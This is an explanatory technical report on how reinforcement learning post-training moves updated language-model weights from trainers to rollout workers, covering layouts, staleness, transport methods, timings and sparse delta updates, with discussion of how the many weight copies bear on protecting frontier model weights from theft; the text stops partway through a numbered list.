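# Weight synchronization in reinforcement learning post-training and the security of frontier model weights

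## What is weight synchronization, and why does reinforcement learning need it?

Weight synchronization is a step in training large language models in which the machines that update a model send its new weights to the machines that generate its practice answers. The weights are the numbers the model has learned, billions of them in a large model, and anyone with the full set and the code to run it can run the model. Developers need this step because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model first learns to predict very large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Engineers call everything after that post-training, and reinforcement learning is the part of it that teaches models to reason at length and to use software tools.

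The leading closed laboratories publish little about how their systems move weights. Most public information comes from open-source training software and technical reports on smaller or openly released models.

### One training step

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) is a survey of sixteen open-source reinforcement learning libraries by a company that maintains such a library itself. It divides one training step into seven phases:

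1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, for example mathematics problems or software bugs to fix.
2. An inference engine, which is a program such as vLLM or SGLang that runs the model, generates several answers to each prompt. Each answer is a rollout, and the machine that generates it is a rollout worker.
3. A reward function scores each rollout, for instance by running tests on the code the model wrote.
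4. The program converts the scores into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its peers.
5. The trainer, meaning the group of machines that updates the model, computes a gradient: the direction in which each weight should move to make the better rollouts more likely.
6. The trainer applies that change and so produces a new version of the weights.
7. The trainer sends the new version to the inference engine, and the next batch of rollouts comes from it.

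Each prompt needs many rollouts because of the fourth phase. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) calls the open-source standard, a rollout's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. Suppose the model answers one problem eight times and gets it right three times, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.375, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375 (many versions also divide by the spread of the scores). If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.

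The seventh phase has no counterpart in pretraining, where the training text exists beforehand and doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, which go out of date as the model changes. A rollout worker that kept using week-old weights would generate the older model's mistakes, and the trainer would correct those instead of the current model's.

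### Why generation takes most of the time

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the slowness of this process to memory bandwidth, because the graphics processor (GPU) has to keep reloading the weights and the stored intermediate results for the text so far. The trainer can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, which is faster.

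Hugging Face estimates this for a typical step with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, or 512 rollouts. If each rollout is a long chain of reasoning of 32,000 tokens, the batch comes to about 16 million tokens. One H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre GPU, generates about 1,200 tokens per second across all simultaneous requests from a model with 32 billion weights, so the batch takes about 3.7 hours. Eight H100s would take about 28 minutes if speed grew in proportion to the hardware. With short answers of 2,000 tokens, one H100 would take about 14 minutes. These figures are calculated from a measured generation speed, not timed in a real training run, and they assume that every rollout reaches the full length.

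In measurements of real runs, generation takes the largest share of each step, though a smaller one than "dominates" suggests. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it takes 49% of the average step, rising to 58% with long chains of reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a mean of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights.

The average also doesn't show how long the slowest rollouts take. In one batch from the same 7-billion-weight model, *EfficientRollout* found that half of the requests finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds. For roughly two thirds of that time, the hardware was working on the last 1% of requests. Tools make this worse, since a rollout may have to wait for a program to compile or a test suite to finish. In one experiment on a coding task, Chen, Cheang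 and Patel recorded a rollout that took about 7,500 seconds, just over two hours.

### Colocated and disaggregated layouts

Engineers can arrange the hardware in two ways. In a colocated layout, the same GPUs generate rollouts and then switch to training, in turns. Synchronization here means rearranging the weights in place, with no transfer over the network. In a disaggregated layout, one group of GPUs trains while a separate group generates, both at the same time, and each new version of the weights has to cross the network between them. (How it crosses is a large subject of its own.)

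The colocated layout needs fewer GPUs, but generation stops during training, and one slow rollout can hold up every machine. Disaggregation removes the wait by letting the two groups overlap. If generation takes time *G* and training takes time *T*, a step takes *G* + *T* when they run in turn and as long as the slower of the two when they overlap perfectly. Overlap can therefore at most double the speed, and only when *G* equals *T*. Based on this reasoning and small-scale tests, *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates a realistic saving of 25–50% per step and rejects the common claim of a three- to fivefold speed-up. Splitting the hardware also creates idle time. *CTRL* (2026) found that four H100s were busy 83% of the time when split into two trainers and two generators, and 96% of the time when all four ran both programs side by side.

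Large runs have reasons to separate training from generation that a four-GPU test does not capture. The report on *GLM-5* (2026), a Chinese open-weight model, explains that rollouts for agent tasks varied so much in length that waiting for the longest ones left GPUs idle, so the developers put training and generation on different devices. Separation also lets a developer size the two groups independently, and the generating group tends to be larger. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training nodes that owns the weights and a larger group that generates. At the top of the published range, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a configured capacity of up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1.

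Even a large group of generating GPUs may be too small to keep the trainer busy. In one experiment by Chen, Cheang and Patel, with 64 training GPUs and 192 generating GPUs, the trainer was idle 30% of the time. In another, with 128 of each, it was idle 74% of the time, partly because the tasks were too easy and the system discarded many rollouts that carried no learning signal. The obvious remedy is to add rollout workers, but each additional replica (a complete copy of the model in the rollout fleet) is another place from which someone could steal the weights.

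Sources disagree about how common the disaggregated layout is. Hugging Face calls asynchronous training, in which the two groups run at their own pace, the dominant approach at scale, but *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most large-scale implementations remain synchronous. Hugging Face surveyed libraries designed around asynchronous training, so the agreement it found among them partly reflects that selection. The model reports are better evidence. GLM-5, Mellum2 and Beam all separate the two groups, as do *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) from NVIDIA and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). However, these reports come from a handful of developers who chose to publish, so they are not conclusive evidence of what the closed laboratories do.

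Reinforcement learning does not strictly require synchronization. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which one engine uses a single copy of the weights for both training and inference, with no transfer and no separate fleet. This design is unusual, and the same report notes that in standard designs, both colocated and disaggregated, the inference engine keeps its own copy.

### Staleness

Once the two groups overlap, rollouts begin to lag. A worker starts a long answer with version 9 of the weights, and by the time the answer reaches the trainer, the trainer has moved on to version 12. The staleness of that rollout is 3: the number of updates by which the weights that generated it trail the trainer's. *DORA* (2026) writes the usual rule as

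v(θ) − v(wᵢ) ≤ K

where v(θ) is the version number of the model in training, v(wᵢ) is the version that generated rollout *i*, and K is the limit that the developer sets. In a strictly synchronous system that takes one update from each batch, the difference is always zero. NVIDIA held its rollout workers to at most one step behind for Nemotron 3 Super, while Chen, Cheang and Patel allowed 16 in their runs.

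Some systems replace a worker's weights while it is still generating a rollout, so the beginning of the rollout comes from one version of the model and the end from another.

Stale rollouts train the model on behaviour it may no longer have, and if they are too stale, they can destabilize training. Developers discard the oldest rollouts, limit how far generation can run ahead of training, or give stale data less influence on the update. They also send new weights often. A run that tolerates more staleness can synchronize less often, so experiments measuring that tolerance are important for security.

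### Earlier actor-learner systems

The pattern of replicas, periodic synchronization and a limit on staleness is older than language models. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced Gorila, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. A "parameter server" spread over 31 machines held the master copy of the network. One hundred "actors" played the games, each using its own replica, which it refreshed from the server before every move. One hundred "learners" computed gradients from the recorded play and sent them to the server, which discarded any gradient computed from weights that were too old.

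Three years later, *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) moved closer to the present arrangement. Each actor fetched the latest weights from a central learner, played for a fixed number of steps, and sent back only the record of its play. The DeepMind team called the resulting delay "policy-lag". To correct for it, the learner scaled the update for each action by π/μ, where π is the probability the current model gave the action and μ is the probability the older model had given it. The learner capped this ratio so that no single action could count for too much. Several libraries in Hugging Face's survey now use the same kind of capped ratio for language models.

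The weights sent during synchronization have grown much larger. The two networks in the *IMPALA* experiments had 1.2 and 1.6 million parameters, so the larger would take up about 6 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about ten thousand times as much, and frontier models are larger still.

SEED RL, a system from that period, avoided sending weights to its actors. According to the survey *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it ran the network centrally, and the learner and actors exchanged only game states and actions. Language model developers can likewise keep weights off the machines that run tools and tests, but generating text requires heavy computation, and the thousands of GPUs that do it need the model in their memory.

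### What the flow means for security

During pretraining, the weights circulate among the trainers and are periodically saved to storage as checkpoints. Deployment copies a finished model to the machines that serve customers whenever the developer releases a new version or adds capacity. Reinforcement learning in a disaggregated layout instead repeatedly copies an unreleased model, perhaps the developer's most capable, out of the training group. *RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a step lasts minutes or even hours and that a run can continue for weeks or months. At one transfer per step, that implies hundreds or thousands of transfers.

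A new version normally overwrites the last, so the number of copies does not grow with each transfer. In the experiment with 192 generating GPUs, the fleet ran 24 instances of the inference engine, each with the whole model, and every update replaced those 24 copies. But a thief needs only one complete version, and one from late in the run would probably be almost as useful as the final model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, assumed in its report on protecting model weights that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent. That assumption is weaker on a network that carries complete copies of the model every few minutes.

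Stolen weights are valuable because they embody the data, algorithms and computing power a rival would need to reproduce the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. To use a stolen model, a thief needs hardware for inference, which is cheap by comparison, and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer cannot monitor what the stolen copy does, refuse its users' requests or close their accounts. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways around a security system, and warns that such copies leave weights open to theft even where protection is otherwise comprehensive. From a fairly low level of security upwards, it advises keeping all copies on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. This is harder with a rollout fleet, which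 needs copies of the weights on many machines.

RAND grades protection by the attacker that a system can probably withstand. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, and SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. The levels draw on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some doubted that any system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and a draft SL5 standard has appeared since. In RAND's outline of SL5, weights stay on a completely isolated network except in production use. A rollout fleet is hard to classify under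 that scheme because it belongs to training but runs much of the same software as a production service.

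## How do new weights get from the trainer to the rollout workers?

In a disaggregated layout, the trainer ends each step with a new version of the weights spread over tens or hundreds of GPUs, and every rollout worker needs its part of that version in its own memory. A full-weight update sends all the weights, including any that the last step left unchanged. (Some systems send only a delta, which contains the weights that changed.)

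Sending data over the network takes up only part of the time needed for a weight update. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of a training system for a Qwen model, describes a trainer that sends about 260 GB to six inference engines after every step. The network carries about 390 GB per second between two machines, so each receiving machine could receive the data in about 0.7 seconds. Measured updates took 15 to 18 seconds because the system also had to gather, convert and load the weights.

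### Why the two sides store the same weights differently

A very large model does not fit on one GPU, so the trainer and the rollout workers each divide it into shards, one per GPU. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across GPUs. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a run of consecutive layers. In mixture-of-experts models, layers contain many small sub-networks ("experts"), and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. Large systems combine all three methods.

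The trainer and the rollout workers rarely use the same combination. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a weight-transfer library from Meta and Harvard, explains that training needs memory for gradients and other working data as well as the weights, so one training copy often takes up more GPUs than one rollout replica. Training also processes large batches, which suit long pipelines, while an inference engine has to produce the next token quickly. In the paper's largest experiment, which used the trillion-parameter open-weight model Kimi-K2, the trainer occupied 32 eight-GPU machines and each rollout replica occupied four machines.

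Even when the trainer and the rollout workers hold the same matrix, they may arrange it differently in memory. An attention layer has three matrices called Q, K and V, which inference engines usually merge so that the GPU can do one multiplication instead of three. According to *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Megatron, a widely used training program, also merges them but interleaves their rows in groups. The weights may also differ in precision, since trainers commonly keep them in BF16, which uses two bytes per number, and rollout workers often use FP8, which uses one, to save memory and computation. For these reasons, PyTorch's *Weight Synchronization* documentation warns that developers cannot simply save the weights on one side and load them on the other.

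### The steps of an update

Most systems begin by stopping generation, but libraries differ in how abruptly they stop. In Hugging Face's survey of sixteen libraries, seven wait until a whole batch of rollouts is complete. Some let running requests finish but accept no new ones. Others abort the requests and later resume them from the partial text. One library, PipelineRL, pauses for no longer than the gap between two tokens, which is a few milliseconds.

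The trainer must then make its shards available. The simplest method is to gather them, which means that the trainer's GPUs exchange shards until at least one GPU holds each complete tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix). No GPU has room for the whole model, so the trainer gathers one layer at a time. In *FlashNext-RL*, a layer is about 4.8 GiB, and the trainer sends it in messages of at most 1 GiB to limit the memory that the receivers need. Gathering is harder with larger models. Hao, Hegde and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* that one layer of Kimi-K2 takes up about 30 GB in BF16. The alternative is to leave most shards where they are and work out which bytes on which trainer GPU belong at which position on which rollout GPU.

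To convert names and layouts, the trainer usually puts its tensors into the format in which developers publish model files, and the inference engine's ordinary loading code then converts them again. In vLLM, according to Hao and colleagues, that code merges tensors, rearranges them, selects the parts a worker needs, cuts out the worker's shard, copies it into a buffer, processes it (for example by lowering the precision) and copies the result into place. Sending each worker only its own shard requires knowing in advance what the first four operations will do, and they vary from model to model.

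Developers have found several ways to obtain this information:

- Awex, a system from Ant Group, uses hand-written rules for each model and each pair of programs. Jiang and colleagues object that it cannot handle a model missing from the rules, and that it can fail without warning when a new version of the engine loads weights differently.
- Hao and colleagues pass a dummy tensor, which has a shape but no data, through vLLM's real loading code. The dummy records every operation, and the system reuses the record at each update. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes a similar method. It breaks down if the loading code inspects actual values.
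- Jiang and colleagues number every element of the model file, run the loading code on those numbers instead of the weights, and see where each number ends up.
- LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*, on a mechanism for the SGLang engine, avoids the question. Each training process keeps a shard-sized copy of the engine's model in ordinary CPU memory, loads the new weights into it with the engine's own code, and sends the result.

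Weights can be converted to a different precision before, during or after the transfer. To convert BF16 to FP8, a program typically divides the weights into blocks and uses every value in a block to compute its scale factor. Converting on the trainer's side halves the data to send but may require more gathering first. Converting on arrival is simpler. Xiao and colleagues convert during the transfer and found that FP8 updates were 1.9 times faster than BF16 updates. WeightBridge does not yet support different precisions on the trainer and the rollout workers.

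Lower precision also makes the rollout worker's model slightly different from the trainer's. NVIDIA's *Checkpoint-Engine Refit* guide reports that in a test with a small model (0.5 billion parameters), the log-probabilities of the BF16 and FP8 versions differed by 0.095 on average, or a factor of about 1.1 in the probability of a token.

After the transfer, each worker moves the weights from a staging buffer into the memory locations that its GPU programs already use, records the new version number and resumes generation. Staging space is scarce. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a trillion-parameter model took up more than 60 GB of each 80 GB GPU and left less than 5 GB for transfer buffers, so their system sends the model in rounds.

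### The transports

Hugging Face compared the ways in which its sixteen libraries moved weights in March 2026. Some libraries offer more than one.

| Transport | Latency | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL broadcast | about 100–500 ms | PipelineRL, SkyRL, SLIME, MILES, ROLL, OAT, NeMo-RL, PRIME-RL, open-instruct, AReaL |
| NCCL with tensors grouped in buckets | about 20 ms | verl |
| Key-value store and shared memory | low | TorchForge |
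| Memory shared between two programs on one GPU (CUDA IPC) | very low | NeMo-RL, MILES |
| Transfer between device groups in JAX | low | Tunix |
| Files and an HTTP request | medium | PRIME-RL, AReaL, ART |
| HTTP upload | high | verifiers-rl |
| Files and a restart of the engine | very high | Atropos |

The latencies do not apply to frontier models. Hugging Face's figure of 100–500 milliseconds is for models of about 7 billion parameters, and broadcasting a model a hundred times larger takes around a minute. The table also omits direct RDMA transfers between trainer and rollout GPUs, which several projects have published since.

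**NCCL broadcast.** NCCL is NVIDIA's library for communication among a fixed group of GPUs. In the usual arrangement, the trainer gathers each tensor on one GPU (or on one GPU per pipeline stage), which then broadcasts it to every rollout GPU. Each receiver keeps only its own shard, so if eight GPUs share each matrix, each discards seven eighths of what it receives. Every member of the group must call the same operation at the same time, so one slow worker delays the rest, and one failed worker can make the whole transfer fail. Even so, Prime Intellect thinks NCCL is often the best choice for developers who do not need a changing fleet or the full speed of the network, because it is easy to set up and reasonably fast.

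**The trainer can push weights with RDMA writes.** With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The machine that starts the transfer needs the memory address and an access key, which the other machine creates when it registers that memory with its network card. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues) describes such a system at Perplexity, an AI search company. At the start of a run, a controller collects the name, shape and location of every tensor on both sides, works out what each training GPU will send to each inference GPU, and gives that schedule to the trainers. After each step, the controller signals the training GPUs, and they write the new weights directly into the inference GPUs' memory. The inference machines take no part in the transfer and are not notified of it.

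**Rollout workers can pull the weights with RDMA reads.** Each worker needs the trainer's addresses and keys, and decides when to read. Prime Intellect built its system from two open-source NVIDIA components. NIXL, the NVIDIA Inference Xfer Library, performs the reads. The trainer uses ModelExpress, a directory, to publish a table of its tensors with the GPU and memory address of each piece. Each worker plans its reads from this table once. At each update, the trainer announces when a group of tensors is ready, and the workers fetch their parts and convert them while the next group is being transferred.

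NVIDIA designed ModelExpress to find an existing copy of a model on the network before loading one from storage. The uses NVIDIA lists extend beyond reinforcement learning and include customer-facing services that add replicas. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software, a new worker queries the ModelExpress server for a compatible source and copies the weights from a worker that is already running the model, or loads them from storage if there is no such source.

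*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extends this idea to training at ByteDance, which uses the system in production. A central server records which GPUs hold which version but never stores or transfers the weights. A worker that needs a version requests a source GPU from the server and reads the weights directly from that GPU. Once it has finished, it becomes a source for other workers, so a rollout worker can get new weights without contacting the trainer.

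**Transfer through CPU memory.** The trainer can copy the weights into CPU memory and continue training while the workers fetch them at their own pace, but this adds copying. Ye and colleagues sent 40 GB between two eight-GPU machines through the object store of Ray, a popular framework for distributed programs. This took 32 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for direct RDMA between GPUs, and the store commonly crashed when they sent more than 300 GB at once. Better software narrows the gap. When Jiang and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model, GPUs were idle for an average of 0.14 seconds per direct transfer and 0.61 seconds with staging in CPU memory on both sides. They expect staging to be worthwhile where the network between the trainer and the workers is slow.

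**Files on shared storage.** The trainer writes the weights to a shared disk or cloud storage, and the workers load them from there. LMSYS says this takes several minutes for Kimi-K2. Prime Intellect considers this method usable for smaller models, or for deltas sent between data centres.

PyTorch's documentation treats who initiates the transfer as a basic design decision. The trainer can push the weights, the inference engine can request them, or both can use an intermediate server. This choice largely determines what information each side needs about the other.

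| Transport | Who starts the transfer | Who must know whom | Can receivers join during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL broadcast | The trainer, with every receiver taking part at the same time | All belong to one group, fixed in advance | Only after the system rebuilds the group |
| RDMA write (push) | The trainer or its controller | The trainer needs the address and key of each receiver's memory | In principle, with a new transfer plan |
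| RDMA read (pull) | The rollout worker, once a version is ready | The worker needs the address and key of a source, often from a directory | Yes, usually at the next update |
| CPU-memory store | The trainer deposits and the worker fetches | Both need access to the store | Yes |
| Shared files | The trainer writes and the worker loads | Both need access to the storage | Yes |

Whether rollout workers can join or leave during a run depends as much on the software around the transport as on the transport itself. The verl library can add and remove receivers under NCCL because it rebuilds the group, while WeightBridge uses RDMA but plans for a fixed set of workers. Hao and colleagues provide the best demonstration of joining during a run. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with four rollout replicas and deliberately stopped an inference engine at steps 20 and 40. The other engines kept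 running, and the stopped engine received the current weights at the first update after it returned. Prime Intellect's design also removes the fixed group, but the company had not yet built automatic scaling on top of it.

### A lower bound for GLM-5.2

Prime Intellect calculated the shortest time in which any software could update GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that takes up about 1,600 GB in BF16. The trainer had 64 GPUs and the single rollout replica had 32, each with its own network card. If the weights are spread evenly, each training card must send

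1,600 GB / 64 = 25 GB

and each rollout card must receive

1,600 GB / 32 = 50 GB.

All cards work at the same time, so the busiest ones set the limit. A card of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB per second:

T_min = max(25 / 50, 50 / 50) = 1.0 second.

With cards twice as fast, the limit is 0.5 seconds.

The company then timed complete updates, including the pause, the conversion to FP8 and the restart of generation, on twelve machines with eight H200 GPUs each. The median over 15 updates per method was 86.1 seconds for the NCCL broadcast and 9.3 seconds for RDMA reads. Changing how the engine pauses cut the RDMA time to 3.9 seconds.

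A single sender explains much of the NCCL figure. If all 1,600 GB leave through one card at 50 GB per second, sending them takes 32 seconds, not counting gathering and loading.

For the RDMA reads, Prime Intellect found two main reasons for the gap. Each rollout GPU received about 2.2 times the estimated 50 GB, because some tensors need conversion steps that force a worker to fetch more than its own shard, and because the parts of the model outside the experts divide less evenly than the estimate assumes. The extra data raises the minimum transfer time to about 2.2 seconds. The network cards ran close to their maximum speed, at about 45 of 50 GB per second.

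The other reason was the pause. The 32 rollout GPUs depend on one another's experts, so if one stopped alone, the others would wait for it indefinitely. Each GPU therefore keeps working until all have agreed to stop, but vLLM checked for agreement only once every 32 rounds of processing, so the wait could take 3 to 6 seconds. Checking every round reduced the median from 9.3 to 3.9 seconds, though Prime Intellect was still working with vLLM's developers to measure whether the extra checks slow generation.

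The one-second bound applies to one replica. If the trainer had to serve 16 replicas directly, each training card would send 400 GB, which takes 8 seconds. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by having the trainer send only one copy in total, in pieces, which the rollout workers then pass on to one another. Their lower bound is

T_min = max(M / B_T, M_v / B_v)

where M is the size of the model, B_T is the trainer's total sending capacity, M_v is the amount that rollout machine *v* needs and B_v is the speed at which it can receive. The slowest machine determines the result, but the number of replicas drops out. In their test with 16 replicas, an existing method in which the trainer served every replica took 34 times as long as WeightBridge. The price of this efficiency is that rollout workers send out the weights as well as receiving them.

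### Timings from other systems

Four projects have published timings for Kimi-K2 on clusters of H100 or H200 GPUs.

| System | Precision | Training GPUs | Rollout GPUs | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licker and colleagues (Perplexity) | BF16 to FP8 | 256 | 128 | 1.3 s |
| LMSYS (SGLang) | FP8 | 256 | 256 | 7.2 s (53.3 s with NCCL) |
| Hao and colleagues (vLLM) | BF16 | 256 | 128 | 7.53 s |
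| Jiang and colleagues (WeightBridge) | BF16 | 256 | 256 | about 2.7 s, calculated from their reported ratio to the lower bound |

These figures are not a fair ranking of the systems, because the amounts of data differ and the measurements start and end at different points. LMSYS started timing only after the engine had paused, so its figure leaves out the wait for the pause, which took several seconds at Prime Intellect. Perplexity's breakdown has no entry for a pause, and the company used its own inference engine.

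In a transfer that took 1,233 milliseconds, one training GPU spent 518 milliseconds reconstructing full tensors and 357 milliseconds waiting for other GPUs. Transfer and other work that did not overlap with the preparation took only about 42 milliseconds. By Prime Intellect's method, the network would need at least roughly 0.6 seconds for this setup, so little room for improvement remains.

LMSYS accepted a slower transfer to stay compatible with the models and precisions that SGLang already supports. Its method needs an extra 32 GB of CPU memory for each training process and does not speed up every model. Synchronization time fell from 58.3 to 8.5 seconds for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, but rose from 2.5 to 4.2 seconds for a GLM model with 30 billion parameters, because loading the copy in CPU memory took more time than the better network use saved.

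Hao and colleagues moved 7.9 TB per update to four replicas. They estimate that their hardware needs at least about 1.25 seconds for this, but vLLM's loading code forces the trainer's eight pipeline stages to send one after another, which raises the realistic minimum to 5 seconds. In their tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-235B on four machines, a broadcast took 64.7 seconds. Sending each worker only its shard reduced this to 25.0 seconds, even though every trainer GPU still gathered all of the model's roughly 37,000 tensors. Leaving the experts where they were and gathering only within each pipeline stage cut the time to 5.6 seconds, and overlapping the remaining steps cut it to 3.5 seconds.

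WeightBridge reports reducing GPU idle time by up to 42 times compared with Miles, an open-source training framework, but that figure comes from its smallest test, a 16-billion-parameter model on two machines. For Kimi-K2 on 64 machines, the reduction was 5.4 times compared with Miles's RDMA method and 16.6 times compared with its broadcast method. TensorHub's largest reported reduction compared with NCCL was 6.7 times, in a training task on 1,024 GPUs.

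Updates can be slow even without a network between the two programs. *Efficient RL Training*, on the slime framework, reports that synchronization in a colocated layout initially took 60 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, although Hugging Face calls it essentially free. Grouping about 2,000 separate calls to the engine into about 120, along with other changes, cut the time to 7 seconds. NVIDIA (2025) reduced an update of DeepSeek V3 from 692.5 to 47.2 seconds in its NeMo-RL library. Most of the original time, 558 seconds, was spent passing GPU memory references to the engine.

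Faster transfers help less when the rest of the step takes longer. In one production workload that Jiang and colleagues observed, GPUs spent up to 27% of the running time waiting for weights. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, updates became 5.5 to 6.8 times faster, but the system generated only 5.5% to 6.7% more tokens per second. That implies the original updates took only about 7% of the running time.

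## How do small updates let rollout fleets run far from the trainer?

Updating the weights in a few seconds requires the fast network inside a single cluster. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 87.5 minutes to travel between two Amazon cloud regions. If a training step takes a few minutes, a rollout fleet in the second region would always be many versions behind.

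Developers avoid this problem by sending deltas, which contain only the weights that changed. A typical reinforcement learning step changes about 1% of the weights that rollout workers store, so the delta is small enough to send over an ordinary internet connection. The rollout workers can then run in another country or on another company's machines.

### Why most weights look unchanged after a step

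The trainer usually keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, which uses four bytes per number, and sends the rollout workers a copy rounded to BF16. BF16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so a weight *w* in the rounded copy changes only when the master copy has moved far enough to round to a different value, a distance of about |w|/256.

How far the master copy moves depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes. Most language model developers use a form of Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. The result is usually no larger than about 1, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η (a small number that the developer sets), however large the gradient is. A single step is therefore likely to change the rounded copy only if

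η > |w|/256.

For a weight of 0.02 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is typical of reinforcement learning, the threshold is 0.02/256, or about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, 26 times the size of the update. The exact number of steps depends on where the weight lies between two BF16 values. The closest BF16 value to 0.02 is about 0.0200195, and its neighbours are about 0.000122 away. The master copy would have to move up 27 times in a row, or down 14 times, before the rounded copy changed.

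The small updates still add up in the master copy. Weights are at different distances from the next boundary, so some cross one at every step. If all weights near 0.02 moved steadily in one direction, about one in 40 would cross at each step (0.000003 divided by 0.000122). Fewer do in practice, because gradients often change sign and cancel out.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a mathematical version of this explanation. They prove that, without weight decay, an Adam step cannot settle above

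η × √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)),

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two running averages forget old gradients. With PyTorch's default values of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is 10η. With the values of 0.9 and 0.95 that many language model developers use, it is about 1.4η. Even the higher limit, 3 × 10⁻⁵ in the example, is less than half of the threshold for a weight of 0.02. An ordinary step of size η can be expected to show only in weights smaller than 256η, or about 0.0008. In the five models that the two researchers examined, 95–98% of the weights were larger than that.

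### How many weights change in practice

Miahi and Belilovsky trained these five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. They ran 400 steps with four random seeds and compared the BF16 weights bit by bit before and after each step. On average, about 99% of the weights were identical, and even the worst steps left more than 98% unchanged. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero, so the trainer was adjusting nearly every weight, but rounding to BF16 hid most of the changes. More than 98% of the weights were still the same after eight steps.

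Raising the learning rate can make more weights change, but in these experiments rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ destabilized training. The learning rates that work for reinforcement learning therefore mostly keep deltas small.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both copies of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter model trained in five reinforcement learning settings, including one with agent tasks. Each synchronization left 99.3–99.4% of the BF16 weights unchanged, although more than 99.4% of the FP32 master weights had changed. In one of these settings, 2.4% of the weights changed in FP16, which is finer than BF16, and only 0.07% changed in the coarser FP8. In four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from the first synchronization onwards.

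Jiang, Li and colleagues found that 0.6–1.2% of the weights changed per step in six open-weight models trained on software-engineering tasks, though they averaged only the first five steps. These studies agree, which is good evidence that few weights change per step in ordinary reinforcement learning of open models, but this may not hold for every training method. Miahi and Belilovsky warn that other optimizers, such as Muon, might not behave like Adam, and they cite research in which training entirely in FP32 removed the effect.

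Fireworks AI, a company that runs inference for other developers' training, reports that the average delta for a frontier-size model is 20.3 GiB, or 1.98% of the 1,024 GiB full checkpoint. Over 50 steps, traffic between regions fell by about 94% rather than 98% because the company also sends a full checkpoint occasionally (two full checkpoints and 48 deltas would give roughly that reduction). Fireworks sells this service and describes the test only as a "sample setup", so its figures are weaker evidence than the academic measurements, but they are in the same range.

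### Anchors and deltas

A delta must record which weights changed and their new values. In a simple format, each changed weight needs four bytes for its position and two for its value, while a full copy needs only two bytes per weight. If 1% of the weights change, the delta is about 3% of the full size. Hu and colleagues shrink the delta by storing the gaps between positions, which are smaller numbers, and by compressing the values. They calculate that each changed weight then takes about 3.2 bytes, which makes the delta for their 30-billion-parameter model about 100 times smaller than a full copy.

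Most systems send the new value itself. Overwriting the old value gives the rollout worker exactly the trainer's BF16 weights, whereas adding a difference to the old value could introduce rounding errors that build up over many updates. For most weights, NeMo-DCR instead sends an XOR mask, which marks the bits that differ between the old and new values, and the receiver flips those bits. In tests on a Qwen model, using masks where possible made deltas 38–40% smaller than overwriting alone. However, only someone who has the old value can recover the new one from a mask.

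Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an open-source version of the whole process in the company's TRL training library. The trainer and the inference engine exchange weights through a bucket, a cloud storage folder that both can reach:

1. The trainer saves a BF16 copy of the weights before the optimizer step and compares it with the weights afterwards.
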